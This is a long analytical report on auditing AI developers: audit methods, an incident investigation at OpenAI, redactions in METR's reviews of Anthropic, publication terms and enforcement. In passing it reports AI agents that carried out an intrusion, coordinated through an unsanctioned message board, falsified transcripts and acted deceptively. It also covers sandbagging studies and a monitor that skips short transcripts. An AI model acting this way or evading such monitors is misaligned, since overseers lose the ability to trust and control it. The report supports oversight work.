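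**Sparse autoencoders** break activations down into many smaller features, which researchers then try to label. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic had four teams investigate a model that it had secretly trained to pursue an odd goal. Three teams found the goal, some with the help of such features. The fourth, which could only query the model, did not. The successful teams could also search the training data, so the experiment is stronger evidence for deeper access in general than for sparse autoencoders. In the same month, Google DeepMind reported that the features did worse than simple probes at recognising harmful requests, and gave the method a lower priority.

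Tracing a model's computation step by step gives the most detailed explanations. It is practical for one suspicious reply but takes too much work for a thousand transcripts. When Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025, it got satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours.

Fine-tuning is better established as a test for hidden abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team from UK AISI and its partners trained models to underperform on purpose, and another tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Training the suspected models on correct answers consistently restored the hidden ability, but it also raised the scores of some models that had not been trained to underperform.

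Together with AuditBench, where white-box tools never beat the best black-box ones, these results suggest that auditors should use white-box methods mainly to find leads and test particular suspicions. Auditors should not clear a model because a probe found nothing. Goodfire's later pilot at OpenAI does involve model internals, so it may soon provide better evidence of what outside specialists can do with a leading proprietary model.

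### Too little time

At OpenAI, the full copy of the message board arrived late on the last day of the planned visit. In their first draft, the investigators wrote that they could draw no confident conclusions. On later visits, they filled many of the gaps and corrected errors. Until the third visit, for example, they had mistaken an agent's name that kept appearing in the messages for the name of a project phase. They never reran some of their analyses from earlier visits on the fuller data.

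*Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, says that outside evaluators, including government ones, lack the time and model access for rigorous testing. Developers also know more about their own training runs than a third party can feasibly learn. Apollo Research suggests that evaluators can offset this disadvantage by specialising and working with several developers, so that they do not have to rebuild the same expertise for each visit.

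It also helps to prepare before the visit. On 28 July, the day before the agreement with OpenAI, METR published a list of questions that any such investigation should answer, and six of the seven agreed questions closely resembled questions on that list. Auditors can also ask for a description of every dataset and a small sample before they travel. On site, they should request the largest datasets first, because those take longest to arrive, and keep at least a day to check the draft while they still have access.

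### Records chosen by the developer

OpenAI assembled the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. This was a sensible way to find relevant material quickly, but it could miss agents that had planned, advised or passed on messages without carrying out any of the intrusion themselves. The selection could therefore be misleading even if nobody intended it to be.

The investigators found a good way to measure how much activity was missing from the transcripts. They drew 100 messages at random from the message board and tried to find the author of each in the transcripts. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and at first they could trace only three of those. With so small a sample, the true share of traceable messages could be anywhere from about 4 to 48 percent, but even at 48 percent, most of the activity was probably missing. OpenAI repeated this with about 300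 messages and traced 25 percent.

METR had asked for broader data on 3 August, but offered to go ahead without it if the report described the gap. OpenAI chose that option because collecting the data would take considerable time. After the next draft said that the transcripts contained only a minority of the relevant activity, OpenAI gathered a larger set and invited the team back. Reporting a specific, measured limitation seems to have been more effective than making a general request.

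The new set included every transcript from the period that mentioned the message board. When the investigators drew another 100 messages, they could link 99 to an agent in the set. This was a large improvement, though the true share could still be about 95 percent.

The check was limited because OpenAI had also supplied the copy of the message board. The agents had used other channels too, and METR did not closely examine OpenAI's estimate that this board held at least 95 percent of their unsanctioned messages on the system concerned. Auditors can depend less on the developer by writing the selection rule themselves and watching the developer run it. They can also compare the result with records that another department or an outside company keeps, such as computing bills or the victim's logs.

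### Staff who hold back

METR described the researchers it met at OpenAI as forthcoming. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers about a month after the report came out, which may make the next group less forthcoming. The three said their dismissal would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns. OpenAI responded to this charge in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

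Self-censorship is the hardest of these failures to detect, because an interview leaves no record of what the person decided not to mention. An auditor might notice that several people use the same phrases, or that nobody volunteers anything that isn't in the documents. It helps to ask for a demonstration instead of an opinion. An engineer can respond to "Show me the last ten alerts you closed" without having to criticise anyone, as they would if asked "Do people here ignore alerts?"

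For the most sensitive questions, auditors could borrow a method from surveys about drug use and tax evasion. Each employee privately tosses a coin. Those who get heads answer "yes" whatever the truth, and those who get tails answer honestly whether they have seen a safety problem that nobody reported. A "yes" then incriminates no one. If y is the share of "yes" answers and p the true share who have seen such a problem, then

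y = ½ + ½p, so p = 2y − 1.

If 60 of 100 employees answer "yes", the estimate is 20 percent. The coin tosses add so much noise that the margin of error is about 19 percentage points either way. The method therefore suits a survey of several hundred staff but would be useless with the nine researchers METR interviewed.

### More records than people can read

Many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If they averaged only 2 million, they would contain about 2 billion words, which would take one person about 65 years to read at 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year. The investigators gave most of the work to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. Even the agents' reports came to well over a thousand pages.

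The analysis agents made mistakes that a careful person probably would not have made. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that considered alerting humans returned ten cases, of which at most six were real. A search for transcripts that agents had falsified missed some that the investigators already knew about. The analysis agents tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about, and one summarised a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive.

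The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the evidence, although it had also taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies but were not confident that they would have detected any. An open model from another company would not have taken part, and running it on OpenAI's own machines would keep the transcripts on site, though it might be less capable.

Auditors who use AI to review transcripts can measure how often it makes mistakes. They can hide transcripts with known contents among the real ones and count how many the AI misses. They can also check a random sample of its classifications by hand. If 59 in a row are correct, the error rate is probably below 5 percent, since a 5 percent rate would produce such a run less than one time in 20 (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). People should still read every case that an important conclusion depends on.

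A more ambitious remedy is described in *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026), which sets out Transluce's plan to train an AI model on many experiments with another model. An auditor could then ask whether the second model underperforms on purpose and get an answer with test cases. In July 2026 this was still a research plan, and auditors would have to test such an assistant with known cases too.

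## Publishing the findings and judging a redacted report

Readers of an audit report usually can't check the evidence, because the developer shared it on condition that most of it stay secret. They have to decide how far to trust the auditor's account. That decision depends partly on how much the developer could change the draft before publication, and on whether the auditor may tell readers what is missing.

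### From draft to publication

Suppose an auditor has examined how a developer handles alerts about its AI agents. According to the draft report, staff take nine hours on average to review a serious alert at weekends, and the monitor skips any transcript shorter than 200 words. The draft also mentions an engineer who told the auditor that the team had known about this gap since June.

The developer first checks the draft for factual errors. It might point out that the nine-hour average includes a weekend when the alert system broke down. Auditors who have spent only a few weeks with unfamiliar systems will make some such mistakes, and a developer can use one obvious error to dismiss a whole report. But the developer can also use this **factual review** to press for gentler wording. The auditor should therefore ask for comments in writing, keep the final say and publish a list of changes.

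In May 2026 METR (2026) published both an original and an updated review of Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk from its models automating research. It recommended the original, which covers Anthropic's report as METR first received it, and listed the differences in an appendix. This mattered because METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion and had found a miscounted response in the staff survey that Anthropic used as evidence.

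The developer has good reason to redact the 200-word figure, because an attacker who knew about the limit could stay below it. The auditor can still write that the monitor ignores short transcripts, which is what readers need to know. For each redaction, the developer should name the kind of secret it protects, and the auditor should be able to propose wording that keeps the finding.

The auditor can also describe what was redacted without revealing it. After METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, METR's Lucas Sato listed what it had removed: details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato said that these removals had not affected METR's conclusions or tone. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and judged the redactions partly by their scope and by Anthropic's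 justification for them.

A developer can also leave evidence out of its own report without marking a gap, so a report with no blacked-out passages may still be incomplete. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February report contained no specific redactions on which the company wanted comment. But the report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and the staff survey, which the public could not see, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave them out.

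The developer may then ask for a delay so that it can repair the monitor before attackers read about it. The 90 days that security researchers commonly allow would be a reasonable maximum. The delay should have a fixed end, because a developer that could postpone publication until the repair was complete would have little reason to hurry. It should cover only the details that would help an attacker. The auditor could meanwhile publish the rest, including the fact that it had found a serious fault. Long delays do more harm as AI development speeds up. If a company improves its models twice as fast as before, a report delayed by 90 days will be as out of date as one delayed by 180 days would once have been.

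The engineer's remark is harder to publish. The engineer may have misremembered, and colleagues might guess who made it. The developer can solve both problems by giving the auditor an **attestation** to cite, a formal statement that the team knew about the gap in June. A company will probably check such a statement more carefully than an employee checks a remark in an interview, because it could face legal trouble if the statement were false. For the GPT-5 evaluation, METR similarly asked OpenAI to confirm an "assurance checklist" of facts about the model. The evidence for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) included written answers from Anthropic and interviews with its staff.

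An attestation is only the developer's word, so the report should distinguish facts the auditor checked from facts the developer attested to. The developer's lawyers may also change an engineer's statement that "nobody looks at those on Sundays" to "review times vary". If the developer refuses to attest to the engineer's version, the auditor should be free to write that staff gave an account the company would not confirm.

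Finally, the auditor should state what kind of material the developer removed and whether the conclusions depended on it. In this example, this sentence would be enough: "At the developer's request, we removed one number, which does not affect our conclusions." If the auditor has no right to publish such a sentence, readers cannot tell whether a cut was trivial or serious.

### Publication terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

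METR's terms for publishing its work on Anthropic have varied even within a few months. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, METR (2026) drafted a summary of its evaluation, and Anthropic could then review and edit the draft. METR approved the final text, so Anthropic could not make METR endorse a conclusion it rejected, but readers can't tell what the first draft contained.

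In October METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto the review or remove any part of it. They add that Anthropic removed nothing and that none of their conclusions changed while Anthropic was reviewing their work. This is reassuring about the published review, but not about reviews under such terms in general, because the public might never hear of one that a developer had vetoed.

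The table compares these terms with those for METR's November assessment of Anthropic and for two of the pilots at OpenAI. Apollo's terms are those OpenAI announced for all four of its embedded assessors, plus an assurance Apollo received that it could explain the limits of its work.

| Work | Who controls the text | What the developer can remove or delay | What the auditor can tell readers |
|---|---|---|---|
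| METR on Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR drafts, Anthropic may edit and METR approves the result | Any wording, if METR accepts the change | That Anthropic could edit the text |
| METR's review of the risk report, October 2026 | METR, unless Anthropic vetoes publication | Any part | That Anthropic had these rights and removed nothing |
| METR on research acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | METR | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic removed anything, and whether any finding depended significantly on it |
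| Apollo at OpenAI | Apollo | Confidential information; OpenAI may also request a delay | The limits of its work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce | Intellectual property and other non-public information, at OpenAI's request; all results about internal-only models | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether its restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions |

On 15 October, Anthropic said that it could not veto reports by METR's embedded team but could require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have more limited rights to publish. The lack of a veto is a clear improvement, but it is less certain how narrow the redactions will be. Almost everything an auditor sees on site is non-public, so a right to remove any non-public information would be much broader than a right to remove listed secrets, such as training methods.

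METR used another procedure for the risk report it published in May, which covered four developers. It first gave each company a private report. Each company then approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public version after that. So when the companies decided which facts METR could disclose, they had not yet seen the final argument it would base on them.

Unusually, Transluce's terms bar it from publishing any results about internal-only models, which OpenAI's staff use but customers can't. If it finds that only an internal model deceives its testers, it can tell the board's safety committee, which will receive the unredacted findings, but it can't tell the public.

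OpenAI has a commercial reason for this rule, because test results could reveal what its next product can do. But internal models may also be the ones the public most needs to know about. Nearly all the agents in the Hugging Face incident, for example, were copies of one internal model. If the investigators had worked under Transluce's restriction, they could have published very little about how the attack happened. Developers can permit more than this. For METR's May report, all four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and then agreed on what it could disclose. OpenAI could let Transluce publish its results on an internal model once the model is released, or after a fixed number of months if it never is.

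### METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment is the best test so far of how much a redacted report can tell the public. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before and how much of any speed-up came from AI doing part of the research. If AI helps build better AI, which then helps even more, a developer's abilities could soon outpace its safety work.

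Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed Anthropic's researchers about 15 times and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, although it was more open than METR had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it had to rely on Anthropic's scores.

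The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many standard tests into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was about 1.9 times the earlier one.

This figure is less certain than its 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 suggests, because the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. METR got values from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about the difficulty of the test tasks, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. One possible reason is that the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would mean that part of the apparent speed-up wasn't real. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to such tests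 than other companies do.

METR guessed AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's contribution. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but thought factors other than AI had probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. It gave little weight to staff polls in which people felt about 12 times faster at their own work. An engineer who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the training run to finish.

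Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

#### What Anthropic removed

The report runs to roughly 100 pages but leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what had been removed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) particularly regretted that Anthropic had removed the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop progress from speeding up further. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but preferred this report to none, and suggested that Congress demand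 the unredacted version.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it and wrote that readers would have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

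The reason is believable, because evidence about what makes Anthropic's research faster would probably help its rivals too, and Dario Amodei had warned in September against a general speed-up. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). It is hard to tell how that might have influenced the redactions, since fast progress may attract investors but also alarm regulators.

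A reader with only the public figures could reasonably believe that Anthropic had become anywhere from 10 percent faster to almost three times as fast. METR narrowed this to about twice as fast, partly with evidence that nobody else can examine. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement to use its estimate instead of the wider range.

The loss is greater because the hidden evidence is hard to interpret. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, but the redactions keep them from trying. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) had already raised this problem in September. Cotra, who works at METR but was expressing personal views, pointed out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an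 AI system would try to escape human control. An AI auditor often has to invent the method, whereas an accountant can apply accepted rules to secret books. Cotra argued that the field can't develop safety standards if people have to rely on judgements they can't inspect.

This seems right for questions about risk that nobody yet knows how to answer. It applies less to simple facts, such as whether a monitor was running on a given day, which an auditor can verify in secret without losing much.

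The public evidence was enough for one important conclusion, though. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best pace it sustained before AI contributed much. The threshold is met if progress has reached that speed, or the company expects it to, and AI is a plausible cause. Using only the public report, Cotra wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it. Earlier that week, Anthropic had told investors that it might cross the threshold imminently. On 10 November, it said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

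#### Two versions of a risk report

Anthropic had been less open about the same question in its own August risk report. In the public version, the company acknowledged that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that the company might plausibly exceed two overall. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

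The public statement that the figure was "less than two" may well have been true. But the policy's threshold was two, so readers needed to know whether Anthropic was well below it or almost there. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This assessment became public on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July.

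### Monitoring that looked better in public

METR's October review covered a different part of the August report, Anthropic's claim that misaligned models posed little risk of catastrophic harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes saw the internal version of the report but received no other private evidence for the review. They described their work as relatively lightweight and did not yet have the access Anthropic announced that month.

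Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

The internal version also included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, because an attacker could learn from a published example of a monitor failing how to evade the monitor, and the example could end up in a later model's training data. But anyone who read only the public version would probably have trusted the monitoring too much.

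In both parts of the August report, the private material was less reassuring than the public text. Two examples from one company don't establish a general pattern, and the redactions from the GPT-5 evaluation apparently made no difference. Still, the two examples give readers reason not to assume that hidden evidence resembles the evidence they can see.

The October review also shows how useful a single sentence from an auditor can be. METR did not publish the examples, but it told readers which conclusion they supported. That was far more helpful than saying only that Anthropic had withheld some evidence about monitoring.

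### Checking the conditions behind a report

Readers can learn a lot from the conditions an auditor worked under. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency, and evaluators can publish a completed checklist with their report. The checklist has gaps, such as in its question about jobs held during the evaluation, so readers should look for the facts behind the answers. Five questions cover most of what matters, and METR's November assessment shows how to use them.

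1. **Could the auditor see what it needed for each claim?** METR had scores for unreleased models, which suited a claim about how fast models were improving. But those scores come from tasks with clear answers. They are weaker evidence about open-ended research, in which somebody has to decide what is worth trying.
2. **Who could influence the conclusions?** METR controlled its methods and conclusions, although its free tokens and its staff's friendships at AI companies could still have influenced it.
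3. **What did the developer remove, and did it matter?** Anthropic removed most of the best evidence. METR stated this at the top of its report and described every redaction that was important for its conclusions.
4. **Which facts did the auditor verify itself?** METR analysed the data independently, but Anthropic supplied the data and METR did not test the unreleased models.
5. **How old is the evidence?** METR's work ended on 29 October and it published a week later. By contrast, its October review appeared 97 days after the date for which Anthropic had assessed its models.

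By these standards, the November report is strong on disclosure and timeliness, but weaker on verification and on providing evidence that other people can check. A reader can reasonably accept that Anthropic has sped up, while treating the figure of two as METR's informed judgement.

The fourth question is also central to *Frontier AI Auditing*, in which Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels in January 2026. At the lowest level, AAL-1, an auditor examines a particular system for a limited time. At the highest, AAL-4, auditors verify the developer's claims continuously, using methods that should work even if the developer tries to deceive them. A reader can tell from the level what could make a favourable report wrong. A developer might get a good result at AAL-1 by withholding a file, but at AAL-4 it would have to defeat checks designed to catch that.

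METR's November assessment probably belongs nearer the lowest level than the highest, despite its unusual access, because METR worked for a fixed period with data that Anthropic chose to supply. This is not a criticism of either organization's honesty. After its first review of an Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR acknowledged that its practices would not withstand a developer who tried to game them. An auditor should publish the level it worked at and should not imply that a short visit amounted to continuous verification.

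### How much a clean report should reassure

A clean report, meaning one that mentions no serious fault, is less valuable when the audit is narrow or findings go unpublished. A simple calculation shows by how much, assuming that the auditor never raises a false alarm, so every published fault is real.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 developers have a serious fault, and that a full audit finds such a fault 80 percent of the time. Before any audit, the chance that a given developer has a fault is 20 percent. Auditing all 1,000 exposes 160 of the 200 faults and misses 40. The 800 developers without a fault also get clean reports, which makes 840 clean reports in all. The chance that a developer with a clean report has a serious fault is therefore 40 in 840, or about 5 percent.

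An audit might cover only a third of the places where the fault could lie, all equally likely. For example, it might examine the monitoring software but not the model's training or the permissions of AI agents. It would then find about 53 faults and miss 147, and the chance of a fault despite a clean report would rise to about 15 percent. If half of the adverse findings also went unpublished, readers would learn of only about 27 faults, and the chance would rise to about 18 percent.

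| Audit | Faults published | Clean reports | Clean reports that hide a fault | Chance of a fault after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full coverage, everything published | 160 | 840 | 40 | 5% |
| Full coverage, half of adverse findings unpublished | 80 | 920 | 120 | 13% |
| One third covered, everything published | 53 | 947 | 147 | 15% |
| One third covered, half of adverse findings unpublished | 27 | 973 | 173 | 18% |

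In general, let p be the chance of a fault before the audit, d the chance of finding one in a place that the auditor examines, c the share of places examined and s the share of adverse findings published. After a clean report, the chance of a fault is

p(1 − dcs) ÷ (1 − pdcs).

The effects of detection, coverage and publication multiply, so a weakness in one limits what the others can achieve. Suppressing half the findings adds eight percentage points for a full audit but only about two for a narrow one, because the narrow audit found so little.

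The starting figures are invented, and real auditors may do worse. If they matched the 58 percent success rate of the best black-box tool in AuditBench, the chance of a fault after a clean report would be about 10 percent, even with full coverage and full publication.

The calculation can also show the value of letting auditors disclose redactions. Suppose that in the narrow audit, where half of the adverse findings go unpublished, the auditor must say whenever a redaction affects its conclusions. The 27 or so reports that omit a fault the auditor found would then carry a warning. Some of the other reports would carry one too, because developers also have real secrets to protect. If this happened in 30 percent of the 947 cases in which the auditor found nothing, it would add 284 warnings, and in 44 of those cases the developer would have a fault that the auditor missed.

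Of the 311 reports with a warning, 71 (about 23 percent) therefore hide a fault. Among clean reports without a warning, about 15 percent do, the same as if the developer had suppressed nothing. Readers and regulators can use the warning to decide which developers to ask for more evidence, though it doesn't prove that anything is wrong. The warning doesn't cover the two thirds of places that the auditor never examined, so a report should also list those.

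## Enforcing the terms

A developer can sue an auditor who passes a secret to a rival, and an auditor can sue a developer that withholds records it promised to show, but winning would rarely help the auditor. American courts usually award money for a broken contract, and an auditor who works for free has little financial loss to recover. A judge can instead order the developer to keep its promise, but seldom does so when that would mean supervising the two sides' cooperation for months. A four-month audit would probably be over before the judge ruled.

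### What each side can do about a breach

The developer can also enforce the terms without going to court. It can cancel the auditors' accounts the same day, or let them finish and not invite them back. A rich developer may also try to buy its auditor. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned the offer down.

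An auditor who is refused access can complain privately, publish the refusal or leave. The developer can ignore a private complaint. Publishing puts more pressure on it, but the contract has to allow publication. Apollo Research calls the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency", and describes OpenAI's agreement to it as an essential part of their pilot. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. These rights let Apollo put public pressure on OpenAI, but not force it to hand over missing files.

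Leaving is the auditor's strongest threat, but also the one that would harm the auditor most. If a voluntary audit collapses, the developer loses some good publicity, while the auditor loses the access its research depends on. This affects what auditors ask for. In its May risk report on four developers, METR said its need for good relations with the companies had led it to offer them a silent exit and to challenge fewer redactions. If a company can withdraw silently, the public can't tell whether it withdrew or METR never approached it.

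When a financial auditor resigns or is dismissed, a company listed on an American stock exchange must tell investors within four business days and describe any serious disagreements over the accounts in the last two financial years or since. The former auditor then writes a public letter saying whether it agrees with the company's version. A contract for an AI audit could copy these rules almost unchanged. Either side could end the audit, but both would have to publish their reasons, with any secrets removed.

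The contract also needs lighter remedies for smaller breaches. If one auditor takes a notebook home, the developer could exclude that person and let the rest of the team continue. If the developer delivers records ten days late, the audit could run ten days longer. A neutral person named in the contract could decide within a week whether a breach occurred. If the only remedies are suing and publicly breaking off the audit, neither side will want to use them over a late file, so the developer can let small delays add up.

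### Where an auditor can take a complaint

Charnock and colleagues suggest a process by which auditors could escalate serious or unresolved concerns through a series of people and bodies. Developers have agreed to only part of this process.

| Route | The most it could do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A senior employee responsible for safety | Order staff to hand over records or repair a fault | Partly agreed: Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives, but a single accountable person is only a proposal |
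| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Halt the release of a model | Agreed for Transluce, which can also go to the Committee directly |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elect different directors | Proposed |
| A government body | Whatever the law allows, such as a fine | Proposed |

A senior employee at the developer can quickly resolve many disputes about access, because most of them are over a permission that somebody has to grant. Charnock and colleagues want the developer to make this person formally accountable for its response to the audit, to publish which recommendations it intends to adopt, and to report its progress. The weakness of this arrangement is that the same person may be responsible for the safeguards the auditor has criticised.

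OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is further from the daily work and has power over releases. In 2024 OpenAI said that the Committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, an agreement with California's attorney general confirmed that the Committee could require safety measures, including halting a release. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, the most important concession was that the new corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they make decisions about safety and security.

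Critics doubt that the directors can keep the two separate. The website *OpenAI Report Card* points out that nine of the 11 directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, also sit on the company's board. One of the other two is Zico Kolter, who became the Committee's chair in 2024, so the objection is weaker for the Committee than for the board as a whole.

The Committee's main power, to halt a product launch, is also poorly suited to auditors' complaints. Halting a launch over a missing log would be disproportionate, and staff know it. The Committee may be more useful for checking what OpenAI removes from the published findings. It will receive the complete findings from Transluce, so it can compare the two versions and see whether the removed material was confidential or just embarrassing. But the terms Transluce has described don't oblige the Committee to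 tell the public what it concluded.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company who can elect a majority of its directors. Charnock and colleagues name it as a suitable body to hear serious concerns, but METR does not appear to have an agreed right to raise concerns with it. Using the Trust's power over the board would be slow in a dispute about a redaction, but a trustee could still ask a director why METR had not received a file, and the director would have good reason to find out.

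Charnock and colleagues propose a government body to handle particularly serious concerns that nobody inside the company has resolved. It would need legal powers, as the British House of Commons committee on business and science found when it wrote to Anthropic on 27 November about the redactions in METR's November report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the unredacted report or the omitted information, because it was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. The committee therefore knows no more about the report than any other reader. Anthropic could have offered to show the evidence to the committee's advisers in a closed room, which would have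 addressed much of its objection.

### Inspectors with legal powers

American nuclear regulations have long required power plant operators to give the government's resident inspectors immediate, unfettered access, equivalent to that of regular plant employees, once the inspectors have identified themselves and followed the rules on security and radiation. Operators must also give them a free office. Staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to. If an operator breaks these rules, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can fine it more than $300,000 a day for each violation or order the plant to shut down.

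These powers did not prevent a near-disaster at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Resident inspectors had been at the plant for years, and the regulator's staff had known about acid deposits but had not understood what they meant. The regulator had also let the operator delay an inspection of the lid by about six weeks. Its inspector general later found that the cost to the operator had strongly influenced that decision. An AI auditor with every legal power could likewise misread what it sees or hesitate to stop an expensive product.

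International nuclear inspectors' position is closer to an AI auditor's, because a state can turn them away. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two sites in North Korea that it suspected of holding undeclared nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in March announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency's governing board reported the country to the United Nations Security Council in April. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The IAEA could not force its way in, but the 1993 refusal breached a binding agreement, and the agency could report it to a body with the power to impose sanctions. When a developer refuses a voluntary auditor, there is usually no breach of law to report and nobody with a duty to respond.

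### How closely METR's staff resemble bank examiners

Anthropic's comparison of METR's staff with bank examiners is fair about where they work, but much less so about what would happen if Anthropic refused them something.

| Point | US bank examiners | METR's staff at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The government appoints them and the bank cannot send them away | Anthropic invited METR and can end the arrangement |
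| Records | They may examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath | They have employee-like access by agreement |
| Secrecy | Leaking a company's trade secrets is a crime, and examination reports stay confidential | A contract protects Anthropic's secrets, and METR publishes its reports |
| Sanctions | Their agency can fine the bank, order changes and remove executives | METR can publish or leave |
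| Funding | Banks pay compulsory fees to the regulator | METR relies on donors, and Anthropic supplies free tokens |

The most important difference between bank examiners and METR is how they are appointed. A bank cannot remove an examiner whose report angers it. Gyges is right that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and METR's staff know this when they write harsh criticism.

As long as Anthropic is willing to cooperate, METR's access to records may not be much worse than a bank examiner's. The examiner's power to question people under oath matters for the few documents and conversations that a company would most like to hide, and obstructing a bank examination can lead to five years in prison. A bank can also show its supervisors confidential legal advice without losing the right to withhold it from opponents in court. Anthropic has no such assurance when it shows legal advice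 to METR, so its lawyers have a good reason to withhold it. Lawmakers could extend this protection to AI audits without making any audit compulsory.

People outside the two companies probably know more about METR's view of Anthropic than about bank examiners' view of JPMorgan Chase. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that METR can publish its findings about Anthropic without a veto. Even the bank itself is not allowed to publish its examination report. But the examiners' secret findings reach an agency that can act on them, while METR's redacted findings may not.

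METR compares best on funding, because it takes no payment from the developers it assesses. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months before mid-August 2026, so if it lost any one developer's goodwill, it could lose access to that developer's systems but would still have the money to operate. Some bank regulators have been more dependent on the firms they oversee. Washington Mutual, an American savings bank, supplied 12 to 15 percent of the revenue of its regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision. A Senate investigation reported in 2011 that the regulator's examiners had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank between 2004 and 2008. The agency did little to force changes until the bank was close to failure. Banks could also switch regulators by changing their type of licence, which gave the agency a reason to keep Washington Mutual, its largest client,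 happy. Congress abolished the agency after the financial crisis.

Giving METR the legal status of an examiner would therefore prevent AI companies from revoking its access, but a regulator that relies on fees from four or five of those companies could end up in the same position as the Office of Thrift Supervision.

### What the law requires of AI developers

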